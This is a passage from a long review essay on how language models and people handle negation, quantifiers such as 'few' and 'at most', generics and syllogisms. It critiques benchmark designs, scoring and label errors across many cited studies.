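Hasan and colleagues also cite a result from Elkins and Chun (2026), *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. Open-source models reportedly backed a prohibited action 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation, and every time when it contained a "compound" one. The study's design supports a milder conclusion.

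Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposal, which came in four forms:

| Form | Proposal | Counts as endorsing the robbery | Rate in the four small open models, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | He should rob the store. | Agree | 24% |
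| Negated | He should not rob the store. | Disagree | 77% |
| Goal | He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store. | Agree | 31% |
| "Compound" | He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. | Disagree | 100% |

Each model answered each form 30 times per dilemma, for 26,880 answers in all. The compound form has one negation and a condition, so it isn't a double negation. The small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) disagreed with it every time. But disagreeing with "He should not save his daughter" is little evidence that they misread "not". The wording makes the proposal sound cruel, and Elkins and Chun say that this form changes more than negation.

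The 77% for simple negation is also hard to interpret. These models disagreed with about three quarters of the "should" proposals and three quarters of the "should not" proposals. A model that ignored "not" would do this, but so would one that tends to answer "disagree" to everything. Scoring is difficult too, because rejecting "should not" does not imply accepting "should", just as "not unhappy" does not imply "happy". Someone may reject "should not" because they think the action is merely permissible. Elkins and Chun argue that this rarely matters in practice, since only one of 198 hand-coded responses took that position.

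The hand-coding showed that the scoring overstated the effect. Of the 102 coded responses scored as endorsing the action, 39 did not really endorse it, and in 25 of those the model's written reasons opposed it. The models had to give their decision before their reasons, so they could not correct the decision. Decision and reasons conflicted in 31.8% of the small models' coded responses, but in less than 5% of the larger commercial models' responses.

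The larger models were steadier but still shifted. American commercial models went from 25% to 34% between the plain and negated forms, and Chinese ones from 37% to 21%. Written reasoning seemed to help. For Grok 4.1, the widest gap between any two forms averaged 47 points without reasoning and 20 points with it. Elkins and Chun tested models' opinions about what other people should do, not whether models obey prohibitions in their own instructions.

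*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a companion audit of 23 models, does mention a real double negation. According to the paper, a model that agrees with "They should do A" ought also to agree with "They should not refuse to do A". The audit collected 39,975 decisions, but it used the same four forms, none of which contains two negations.

The best scores of 2026 come from a test that removes any doubt about what "not" means. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave models small sets of formal rules, written out in English, and asked whether a statement was true. "Not" in these rules means roughly "cannot be proved", as when a court treats a defendant as innocent if no one proves guilt. Logicians have several ways of making that precise, and they disagree when rules run in a circle. Here is the example that Bao and colleagues work through:

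- a is true if b is true.
- b is true if c is not true.
- c is true if d is not true.
- d is true if b is not true.

If b is true, then c must be false, so d must be true, which requires b to be false. If b is false, the same steps lead back to b being true. There is no consistent way to fill in the values, and the answer to "Is a true?" depends on the convention:

| Convention | Answer |
|---|---|
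| Try to prove a, and count failure as "no" | The search never ends |
| Allow a third value, "undefined" | Undefined |
| Say yes if a is true in at least one consistent solution | No |
| Say yes if a is true in every consistent solution | Yes, because there are none to contradict it |

The main test used 120 rule sets, and each prompt stated which of four conventions to follow. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly under all four. OpenAI's older o4-mini scored 98% to 100% on three conventions and 81% on the one with "undefined", mostly because it turned "undefined" into "false". Three open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%. Reordering the rules changed those three models' answers in more than half of the cases, but changed Claude Sonnet 5's in 1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's in none.

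When the prompt named no convention, the two frontier models gave the same answers on all 120 rule sets, following a sensible policy that matches none of the four conventions. A tester who assumed one of them would have marked some of those answers wrong. Something similar may have happened with "Is it not correct that...?", although the models and conditions are too different for a direct comparison.

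Bao and colleagues excluded double negation from the rules, so a rule can include the condition "if c is not true" but not "if it is not true that c is not true". The circular rule sets still require a model to follow three or four negations in sequence, for example from b to c to d and back. The two frontier models did this without error on rule sets of one size, where each negation had its own sentence and an explicit scope.

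## Universal and existential quantifiers

The negative word "no" is also a quantifier, like "all", "some" and "most". Logicians treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets, X and Y. In "All parakeets have two wings", X is the set of parakeets and Y is the set of two-winged things, and the sentence is true if every member of X is also in Y.

| Sentence | True when |
|---|---|
| All X are Y | X ⊆ Y (every member of X is in Y) |
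| Some X are Y | X ∩ Y ≠ ∅ (the two sets share at least one member) |
| No X are Y | X ∩ Y = ∅ (they share none) |
| At least k X are Y | X ∩ Y has k members or more |
| Most X are Y | X ∩ Y has more than half as many members as X |

These definitions give the answers to the two parakeet examples from GLUE. My parakeet is a member of X, so it must also be in Y if X lies wholly inside Y, but not necessarily if the two sets only overlap.

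### Whether "all" implies that any exist

The empty set is a subset of every set. If there are no unicorns, then by the definitions in the table "All unicorns are hairy" and "No unicorns are hairy" are both true, and "Some unicorns are hairy" is false. So "all" entails "some" only if X has members.

Aristotle's logic assumes that the groups under discussion have members, so "All S are P" entails "Some S are P". Logicians call this assumption existential import. George Boole rejected it in the nineteenth century, and modern logic follows him by reading "All S are P" as a conditional, ∀x (Sx → Px), which is true if nothing is S.

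The GLUE example relies on an unstated assumption of this kind. "All parakeets have two wings" implies something about my parakeet only if I have one. Readers assume that I do without noticing, because it would be odd for someone without a parakeet to say "my parakeet". Test builders who put "all" in the premise and "some" in the hypothesis have to decide whether to assume that the things described exist, and a model that follows the other convention will be marked wrong without having made a reasoning error.

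### Whether "some" implies "not all"

By the set definition, "Some of the students passed" is true even if all of them did. But a speaker who knew that all had passed would normally say so, so listeners tend to understand "some" as "some but not all". Linguists call this a scalar implicature. The speaker can withdraw this suggestion without contradiction, as in "Some of the students passed, and in fact all of them did".

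The two readings give different labels for several simple pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | "At least one" | "Some but not all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the students passed. | Some of the students passed. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Some of the students passed. | All the students passed. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Some of the students passed. | Some of the students failed. | Neutral | Entailment |
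| Some parakeets have two wings. | My parakeet has two wings. | Neutral | Neutral |

The GLUE item in the bottom row is a good test because its label is the same whether "some" means "at least one" or "some but not all". An error on any of the other three items could come from the second reading, which is common in conversation.

### Sentences with no quantifier

"Birds fly" has no quantifier, and people accept it although penguins don't fly. Linguists call such sentences generics. No fixed proportion seems to determine when a generic is true. According to Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. But "Canadians are right-handed", an example from *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sounds false although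 most Canadians are. Any threshold low enough to make the mosquito sentence true would also make the Canadian one true.

A generic premise therefore supports a reasonable expectation about an individual without entailing anything about that individual. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports tests of 28 models on 20 patterns of such reasoning. One question was whether "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license" together support the tentative conclusion that Mary isn't an adult. Several of the strongest models of the time did well, but most of the 28 either failed to separate tentative conclusions from guaranteed ones or read the generic as if it began with "all". Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11 points among the models that had scored above 75% without it.

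Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues used word probabilities instead of questions to test what quantity models associate with a generic. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word based on the preceding words, so an expected word has low surprisal. For a sentence like "Tigers have stripes", they put "all", "most" or "some" in front and checked which gave "stripes" the lowest surprisal. They tested three Mistral models on 970 generics from web pages and Reddit. For each model, "all" and "most" each gave the lowest surprisal for about 40% of sentences, and "some" did for nearly 20%, including "Plastics bind heavy metals". A test that treats every bare plural as "all" would therefore conflict with these results on many sentences, and probably with how people read them.

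### Tests that change the quantifier

*Generalized quantifiers as a source of error in multilingual NLU benchmarks* (Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard, 2022) reports that quantifiers are common in existing language-understanding tests and that models tend to do worse on the examples that contain them. Multilingual models also handled quantifiers poorly, though not always worse in other languages than in English.

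Models can answer such tests from background knowledge. Madusanka, Zahid and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to Cui's study in *Not all quantifiers are equal* and designed a task where outside knowledge does not help. Each item describes a small group of people and their occupations, followed by a sentence such as "At least 3 musicians are guitarists". The model must decide whether the sentence is true of the group. A program generated groups at random and selected among them to make "true" and "false" equally common for every quantifier, so guessing scores 50%.

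They first prompted models without training them on the task, using groups of three to six people. They also fine-tuned a small model, Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters, on 72,000 harder items with eight to fourteen people.

| Quantifier | Direction of scope | ChatGPT, untrained on the task | Flan-T5 (11 billion), untrained on the task | Flan-T5 (770 million), fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
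| At least k | Upward | 84.1% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| More than k | Upward | 82.6% | 86.5% | 94.9% |
| Some | Upward | 77.7% | 79.4% | 92.2% |
| All | Upward | 57.8% | 59.5% | 91.4% |
| Most | Upward | 54.6% | 65.7% | 90.4% |
| Exactly k | None | 68.1% | 76.6% | 90.8% |
| Less than k | Downward | 48.5% | 63.0% | 95.1% |
| Few | Downward | 44.4% | 57.6% | 91.1% |
| At most k | Downward | 42.9% | 50.6% | 96.6% |

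ChatGPT scored below 50% on all three quantifiers that are downward monotone in their scope. Difficulty with counting can't explain these scores. "At most 3 musicians are guitarists" is true exactly when "More than 3 musicians are guitarists" is false, so a model that gets 83% on one could get 83% on the other by reversing its answers.

Madusanka and colleagues noticed that the models answered "false" too often on "at most" and "less than". They suggest that real-world knowledge still influenced the answers, since far more than three artists are engineers in the real world, which makes "Less than 3 artists are engineers" false. This can only partly explain ChatGPT's results, because a model that always answered "false" would score exactly 50%, and ChatGPT scored 42.9% on "at most". ChatGPT must have judged some false statements true, as it would if it sometimes treated "at most" like "at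 least".

"All" is upward monotone in its scope and was still hard for the untrained models, so the direction of monotonicity is not the only source of difficulty. A model can confirm "some" by finding one musician who is a guitarist, but to confirm "all" it has to check that every musician is one. Asking for written reasoning hardly helped. ChatGPT's overall accuracy was 62.3% with and without it, and the explanations were often incoherent even when the answer was right.

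Fine-tuning removed most of the differences. The small model scored at least 90% on every quantifier and did best on "at most k", on which ChatGPT had done worst. Its accuracy dropped only slightly when sentences used larger numbers than any in its training data, so it had not just memorized the training sentences. It also handled negation, scoring 93.6% on plain sentences with "most", 92.4% with "not" in the second half, and 88.1% with a negated subject such as "non-musicians". Accuracy fell further when two quantified sentences were joined with "or", reaching 74.2% on "exactly k".

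The scores for "most" may be unreliable because the paper's printed definition compares the number of X that are Y with half the number of X that are not Y, instead of half of all X. Under that definition, "Most dogs bark" is true when four dogs out of ten bark, since four is more than half of six. If the program that labelled the items used the same formula, a model that applied the ordinary meaning of "most" lost marks on groups where between a third and a half of the X were Y.

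### The dispute over "few"

After "Few squirrels gather", a model that took account of "few" should find "nuts" less likely than usual. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, tested 22 models of the GPT and OPT families on 960 sentences from an earlier study of brain responses to quantifiers. The sentences come in sets like this one:

- Most squirrels gather nuts / nails.
- Few squirrels gather nuts / nails.

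For each opening, Michaelov and Bergen compared the surprisal of the two endings. They counted the model as correct if surprisal was lower for "nuts" after "most" and for "nails" after "few", matching people's judgements of which full sentences were plausible. Other sets used pairs like "often" and "rarely".

| Model | Correct after "most" and similar | Correct after "few" and similar |
|---|---|---|
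| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 85.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 94.2% | 8.8% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 91.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| OPT, 125 million | 86.7% | 12.9% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.7% | 3.3% |

With two possible endings, guessing would score 50%. All the models scored far below that after "few", and larger models generally did worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. One possible explanation is that the sentence could continue, as in "Few farmers grow crops in the winter", which is sensible. So Michaelov and Bergen repeated the test with a full stop after the last word. Scores rose a little, to 6.7% for the largest GPT-3 model and 11.2% for the largest InstructGPT model.

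Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same probabilities and argued that the test had measured how certain models were that squirrels gather nuts, which increased with model size. When he removed the quantifier and compared the two endings after "Squirrels gather", the graphs looked almost identical to the originals. He also objected that "nails" is an arbitrary wrong ending, and that a model might shift its probabilities towards some other unlikely word.

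Gupta's alternative compared the same ending after different quantifiers. "Nuts" should be more surprising after "few" than after "most", and "nails" should be less surprising. Larger models did better on this test, and the best, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Suppose a model gives "nuts" a probability of 30% and "nails" 0.1% after "Most squirrels gather", and 20% and 0.2% after "Few squirrels gather". "Few" lowers the probability of "nuts" and raises that of "nails", so the model passes both of Gupta's comparisons. But "nuts" is still a hundred times more likely than "nails", so the model fails Michaelov and Bergen's test. Their test requires the effect of "few" to be larger than the model's original preference for the typical word. That preference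 grows with model size, so scores can fall even while the effect of "few" gets stronger.

Gupta's criticism therefore undermines the conclusion that larger models understand "few" less well. It doesn't show that they understand it well, since 61% is a weak effect, and Michaelov and Bergen had themselves concluded that typicality outweighed whatever the models understood of the quantifier. In the terms used for negation, the larger models were somewhat sensitive to "few", but not enough to change their answer.

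Gupta also reported inverse scaling in the other direction. In a second experiment, which compared each quantifier with no quantifier, larger models got better with "few" but worse with "most". This finding is less convincing than the first because the sentence without a quantifier, "Squirrels gather nuts", is a generic, and generics often mean something close to "most" already. Adding "most" should barely change the probability of "nuts", so a model that understood both sentences perfectly could easily fail the test.

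The measure that Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues used on generics gives more favourable results for "all", "most" and "some". They removed the quantifier from a collection of sentences that people had written with one, then used the model's surprisal to choose a replacement. The most common choice was the original quantifier. This effect appeared only when they measured the surprisal of the words after the verb, not that of the whole sentence, which includes the quantifier and subject. They did not test "few".

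### Syllogisms

A syllogism combines two quantified premises that share a term. It uses four kinds of sentence: "All S are P", "No S are P", "Some S are P" and "Some S are not P". The set definitions show which combinations work:

- All dogs are mammals, and all poodles are dogs, so all poodles are mammals. If S ⊆ M and M ⊆ P, then S ⊆ P.
- All dogs are mammals, and some pets are dogs, so some pets are mammals. The pets that are dogs are inside the set of mammals.
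- Some pets are dogs, and some dogs are brown, so nothing follows about pets. The brown dogs could all be strays.

A syllogism has three sentences, each of one of four kinds, and four possible arrangements of the shared term, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 forms. Of these, 24 are valid in traditional logic. Only 15 are valid in modern logic, because the other nine need the assumption that some group has members. An example of those nine is "All hairy animals are mammals; all unicorns are hairy animals; so some unicorns are mammals".

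Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, used the nine disputed forms to compare successive models. They wrote 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese, each in one of the 24 traditional forms. Half were about subjects that exist and half about subjects that don't. The prompt before each syllogism asked the model to consider whether the terms were empty sets. Each model got two scores, one for agreeing with traditional logic and one for agreeing with modern logic.

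A model that always answers "valid" scores 100% on the traditional scale and 15/24, or 62.5%, on the modern one. Those are exactly the English scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, so its perfect traditional score is no sign of Aristotelian reasoning. The two scores are more informative together. If v is the share of the 15 undisputed forms that a model accepts, and w the share of the nine disputed ones, then

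traditional score = (15v + 9w) / 24

modern score = (15v + 9(1 − w)) / 24

and solving for w gives ½ + 4/3 × (traditional − modern). In English, every model listed here accepted at least 99% of the undisputed syllogisms, except the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which accepted 91% to 94%. They differed on the disputed ones:

| Model | Disputed forms accepted, subject exists | Disputed forms accepted, subject doesn't exist |
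|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning version | 6% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 51% |
| o3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 96% |

OpenAI's models moved from accepting most disputed forms to rejecting all of them, and GPT-5 followed modern logic on all 9,600 syllogisms. Training a model to reason at length had a similar effect at a fixed size, as the two versions of Qwen3-8B show. Asking ordinary models to think step by step moved them only part of the way toward modern logic. But the Llama and Gemma models stayed close to traditional logic at every size, and one reasoning version of Qwen3 accepted more disputed forms in English than its ordinary counterpart.

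A person using common sense might infer "some cats are mammals" from "all cats are mammals", because cats exist, but refuse the same step for unicorns. None of the models behaved this way. Where the two columns differ clearly, the model accepted the conclusion more often for things that don't exist. Zang and colleagues suggest that counterexamples are harder to construct when the subject has no instances. This explanation may be right, but it is a guess. The swing from 3% to 96% in Gemini 3 Pro is large enough to suggest that the model was applying some definite rule to the prompt's question about empty sets.

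Every syllogism in this test is valid by at least one standard, so the test can't show whether a model accepts ordinary fallacies. A shared competition in 2026 covered those.

### Believable conclusions

A 2026 task at SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, required systems to judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, so the correct answer is "invalid". Other items are valid arguments with absurd conclusions.

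The organisers scored accuracy and a "content effect", which is the average of two accuracy gaps. The first is between valid and invalid arguments that are equally believable, and the second is between believable and unbelievable arguments that have the same validity. A content effect of zero is best. For the final ranking, the organisers divided accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect).

Several teams compared a model working alone with a hybrid. In the Gemini and Qwen3 4B hybrids, the model only translated the argument into a standard form, and a conventional program decided whether it was valid. In the hybrid of Llama 4 and Qwen3-32B, the models' majority vote decided most cases, and the program decided only the 76 arguments out of 960 on which the vote split three to two:

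| Model | Syllogisms | Alone | With a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Test set, English | 98.43% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Test set, multilingual | 96.87% | 100% |
| Llama 4 and Qwen3-32B, voting | Organisers' set of 960, English | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 500 training items, English | 84.17% | 95.83% |

The Gemini results come from Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. Gemini rewrote each argument in sentences like "All B are A", and the program looked up the pattern in a list of valid forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score on the English task, using a list of the 24 traditional forms. The answer key follows the same traditional rules, which makes these scores less surprising, but they confirm that the rest is mechanical once the quantifiers are identified.

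Small models were worse at the mechanical part, checking whether the conclusion follows. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 4B was only 79.22% accurate when given the premises and conclusion translated into logical formulas, lower than on the original English. Training can improve accuracy. *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 96.34% after fine-tuning on arguments whose real nouns had been replaced with placeholders.

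How far believable content misled the models is harder to establish. Qwen3 4B alone had a content effect of 14.67, which is much too large to be an accident. Muhamad and colleagues measured 2.13 for Gemini 3 Flash in English and took it as evidence of bias, but Kartáč and colleagues showed that a completely unbiased model also gets a positive score. Each of the four groups in the English test set has only about 48 syllogisms, so accuracy will differ between groups by luck. For a model with accuracy a and N syllogisms in each group, the expected content effect is about

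200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN)

With Gemini's accuracy of 98.43%, the formula gives about 2.0, almost the same as the measured figure. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four submissions to the English task had a content effect larger than chance would explain.

Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, published the four groups separately for their voting system, which combined five pairings of a model with a prompt:

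| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Invalid arguments | 90.2% | 91.9% |

The models did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, as the theory predicts. But believability made a difference of less than two points, while the gap between valid and invalid arguments was about five points. The models' main tendency was to accept arguments too readily.

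Even that gap may come partly from errors in the data. Kartáč and colleagues examined the 21 mistakes that their hybrid made on the first 500 training items and found that the answer key was wrong in ten. For example, the organisers had marked this valid argument as invalid: every animal is flightless, every bird is an animal, so there are no birds that are not flightless. If the other nine errors in the answer key are of the same kind, about 4% of the "invalid" arguments in those 500 are really valid, and a model that labelled them correctly lost marks. This sort of mistake did not appear in the test set, which the organisers seem to have corrected.

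### Wordings that still cause errors

Recent models rarely fail on a plain "all" or "some" in a syllogism. The errors that remain come mostly from less direct ways of expressing the same relations, and they appear both when models judge an argument and when they translate it for a program:

| Wording | Intended meaning | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A number of X are Y | Some X are Y | Gemini 3 Flash rejected valid arguments |
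| There are no X that are not Y | All X are Y | Llama 4 translated it as "No X are Y" |
| Under no circumstances is an X a Y | No X are Y | Llama 4 apparently swapped X and Y or missed the negation |
| It is not true that any X is a Y | No X are Y | Qwen3 4B translated it as "Not all X are Y" |
| Something that is an X is a Y | Some X are Y | Qwen3 4B translated it as "All X are Y" |

"There are no humans that are not made of glass" has the same logical form as GLUE's hummingbird sentence, and it means that all humans are made of glass. A model that misses the second negation reverses the meaning. Akinfaderin and Diallo found that such mistranslations nearly always turned valid arguments into invalid ones. When they let the program decide every case, it was right on about 98% of the invalid arguments but only 52% of the valid ones. A valid argument usually fails if one step is mistranslated,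 but a random error seldom makes an invalid argument valid.

In the multilingual task, Gemini's wrong rejections also involved premises with "no", and its errors were spread across Spanish, Swahili, Portuguese, Dutch, Bengali and Russian.

The last two wordings in the table show disagreements about meaning more than errors. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" could mean that no flower is a plant, as the organisers intended, or that not every flower is. Kartáč and colleagues attributed six of their model's ten mistakes on the test set to differences of this kind between Aristotelian and modern logic, and considered only the other four clear failures.

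## How people do on the same inferences

A low score on "no" or "at most" counts against a model only if people do better on the same sentences, and people find many of these inferences hard. Geurts and van der Slik measured how hard in 2005, with arguments about who played against whom. An argument of the kind they used might say that every pupil played against fewer than five adults and that all teachers were adults, so every pupil played against fewer than five teachers. Participants had to decide whether the conclusion followed. Sippel and Szymanik (2018), in *Monotonicity and the Complexity of Reasoning with Quantifiers*, reprint the success rates for twelve valid arguments:

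| The sentence begins | Then "more than" | Then "fewer than" |
|---|---|---|
| At least | 96% | 53% |
| Every | 91% | 71% |
| Most | 91% | 62% |
| Some | 87% | 60% |
| No | 53% | 73% |
| At most | 38% | 36% |

People were right 91% of the time on average in the top four rows of the "more than" column, where nothing reverses the direction of inference. With one or two reversals, the average fell to about 55%. People scored below chance on "at most", which was also ChatGPT's weakest quantifier in the tests on musicians and guitarists. But all twelve arguments are valid, so someone who rejects any argument that is hard to follow would also score badly, even without having the rule backwards.

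Sippel and Szymanik can reproduce most of this pattern by giving each inference rule a difficulty weight. Downward steps weigh more than upward ones, and the weight increases when the two quantifiers run in different directions or when one reverses the other. Their predictions correlate with the observed success rates at 0.94, though with only twelve data points. They concede that the weights may look "somewhat post hoc".

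With more natural sentences, people recognise downward inferences easily but often accept invalid ones too. In *The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification*, Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree gave 28 students short stories and asked whether it would be reasonable to draw certain conclusions. One story says that almost no campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold, so it follows that almost no campers have caught a cold. The students said yes to 87% of such questions. When the story says "almost every camper" instead, it doesn't follow that almost every camper has caught a cold, because most of them might only have had a sunburn. The students still said yes 42% of the time. They got about 95% of the simple control questions right, so they were paying attention. The phrase "would it be reasonable" may have encouraged them to say yes, since a conclusion can be reasonable without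 being certain.

### Why downward words are hard for people

"Few" could be harder to process than "many" because it is a negative word, as "small" is compared with "large", and because it also reverses inferences, which "small" does not. Agmon, Loewenstein and Grodzinsky (2019), in *Measuring the cognitive cost of downward monotonicity by controlling for negative polarity*, separated the two effects by timing people as they judged whether sentences were true. Some sentences had negative quantifiers, and others had negative adjectives in expressions that are not monotone. Both kinds of negative word slowed people down, but the quantifiers slowed them more, so the reversal itself seems to add to the delay.

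Researchers disagree about why sentences with several such words are harder to process. Grodzinsky, Agmon and colleagues, in *The processing cost of Downward Entailingness*, attribute the difficulty to the number of downward operators in the sentence's logical form. *The Domains of Monotonicity Processing*, which reports error rates and reaction times for sentences with one or two downward operators, attributes it to the number of times the direction actually reverses. *Representational complexity and pragmatics cause the monotonicity effect* compares two explanations, one that people process downward quantifiers in two steps and one based on how people use them in conversation. Both seem to contribute, as the title suggests.

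People can spend an extra moment on "few" and still answer correctly, so their accuracy without a time limit is a demanding standard for a model that has to answer immediately.

### Sentences with two reversals

People often misread sentences in which two negative words act on the same phrase. In four online experiments, Denić, Homer and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of polarity items on inferential judgments*, showed people pairs of sentences about aliens visiting Earth. Participants filled in a bar, from 0% to 100%, to show how naturally the second sentence followed from the first. The average ratings were:

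| Direction | Example of a valid inference | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Every alien saw doves → Every alien saw birds | 87% | 30% |
| Downward | No alien saw birds → No alien saw doves | 78% | 34% |
| Upward, by two reversals | Every alien who did not see doves is hairy → Every alien who did not see birds is hairy | 56% | 41% |

The inference in the bottom row is valid because any alien that saw no birds also saw no doves. In that row, the ratings for valid and invalid inferences differ by only 15 points, compared with 57 for simple upward sentences and 45 for downward ones. The ratings are close to first impressions, since Denić and colleagues discarded answers that took longer than ten seconds.

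A model that did only slightly better than chance on such sentences would therefore resemble many people. But BERT after training on HELP and DeBERTa after training on MoNLI consistently preferred the wrong answer, while people leaned weakly towards the right one.

The averages somewhat overstate how well people do. Denić and colleagues excluded 34 of their 340 participants because their ratings did not change in the right direction between upward and downward sentences. Anyone who ignored "no" and "few", as BERT did after training on MultiNLI, would have been excluded. But such people made up at most a tenth of the participants, and some of the 34 were probably answering at random.

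### Syllogisms

People are less reliable than the best models on syllogisms. Sippel and Szymanik list average success rates for the 24 traditional forms, from a 1999 meta-analysis by Chater and Oaksford. For the 15 forms that are also valid in modern logic, the average is 75%, and the range is wide:

- No mammals are fish, and some pets are mammals, so some pets are not fish. (66%)
- No fish are mammals, and some mammals are pets, so some pets are not fish. (27%)

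The two arguments are equivalent, because swapping the terms in a "no" or "some" sentence doesn't change its meaning. The 39-point difference comes from word order alone.

The average is 10% for the nine forms that are valid only if some group has members. This doesn't show that people follow modern logic. If all dogs are mammals and all poodles are dogs, people will naturally conclude that all poodles are mammals, rather than that some are. Sippel and Szymanik predict that people would accept the weaker conclusion if someone else offered it.

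### The same GLUE items for people and transformers

Most of these experiments used sentences that no model has been tested on. However, Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, gave people and models the same questions from GLUE's diagnostic set and compared which ones were hard for each group.

They kept only questions with a single tag, which left 811, and chose seven categories according to how much pretraining and fine-tuning had improved the models' average score. They reasoned that a large improvement showed that models could solve the category. This method tends to exclude categories in which models keep failing, and neither upward nor downward monotonicity is among the seven. They also merged negation and double negation into a category called morphological negation, so the results don't measure double negation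 by itself.

The models were 183 transformers, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and 57 older recurrent networks. The human group was 27 online workers who had passed several rounds of screening. They answered 15 questions per category and wrote a reason for each answer. For every question, Laverghetta and colleagues calculated the percentage of people and the percentage of transformers that got it right, and then correlated the two:

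| Category | Correlation between human and transformer difficulty |
|---|---|
| Propositional structure ("and", "or", "if") | 0.93 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.86 |
| World knowledge | 0.79 |
| Lexical entailment (such as "dog" and "animal") | 0.62 |
| Quantifiers | 0.57 |
| Richer logical structure (such as time and number) | 0.28 |
| Morphological negation | −0.28 |

With 15 questions, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to stand out from chance, so the bottom two rows show no reliable relationship. For quantifiers, questions that were hard for people tended to be hard for transformers too. Ambiguous wording or wrong labels would produce this pattern, but so would long or complicated sentences. A correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

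On morphological negation, people averaged above 90% and the models 55%. When nearly everyone gets nearly every question right, a few slips decide which questions count as hard, so the lack of correlation is not surprising. The gap in accuracy is more informative, but it probably overstates the difference between people and models. To get a wide spread of ability, Laverghetta and colleagues included untrained models with random parameters and others with no NLI training. If half the models were guessing among three labels, for example, the other half would need to average about 77% to bring the overall average to 55%. The screening also removed workers with very low scores, which raised the human average. In a fuller account, *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models*, Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that 27 people is a small sample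 for this kind of study.

### Labels that a reader could dispute

Some "errors" are answers that many people would give, such as rejecting a step from "all" to "some" because they take "some" to mean "some but not all". This reading is common. According to Sippel and Szymanik, adults in a 2016 study by Katsos, Cummins and colleagues rejected 84% of statements that were true but less informative than they could have been. But van Tiel, Pankratz and Sun note in *Scales and scalarity* that several studies have found that this reading takes extra processing, so the same person may answer differently on different occasions.

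A similar problem affects "not unhappy", which falls short of "happy" for most readers. Hénot-Mortier, in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, describes an experiment in English and French by Ruytenbeek and colleagues (2017) that used pairs like these:

- John is not lucky. Paul is unlucky too.
- John is not unlucky. Paul is lucky too.

"Too" requires the two men to be alike, and the bottom pair sounds odd because "not unlucky" is weaker than "lucky", possibly because a speaker who meant "lucky" would have used the shorter expression. Hénot-Mortier put 107 pairs of opposite adjectives into similar sentences and measured the sentences' surprisal in four models. The odd version had higher surprisal in GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, but not reliably in RoBERTa. So a model that treats "not unhappy" as weaker than "happy" may have learned how people use the words, although Hénot-Mortier thinks word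 frequency explains part of the effect.

Such disputes can lower even a perfect reader's score. If a test has equal numbers of entailment and neutral items, and a share q of its labels are wrong, spread evenly between the two, a perfect reader would score R = 1 − 2q. The 0.80 that experts averaged on GLUE would correspond to q = 0.1, or one wrong label in ten. On MED, the people tested by Basmov and colleagues disagreed with 8.5% of the labels. One in ten is a generous estimate, because it counts every human mistake as a wrong label.

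The table applies that allowance to four earlier results, assuming the model was right on every faulty item. Guessing would score 50% on each.

| Result | Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on MoNLI, two negations that both apply | 8.9% | 18.9% |
| BERT, GLUE downward examples | about 17% | about 27% |
| BERT, MED downward pairs | 22.8% | 32.8% |
| ChatGPT, "few" | 44.4% | 54.4% |

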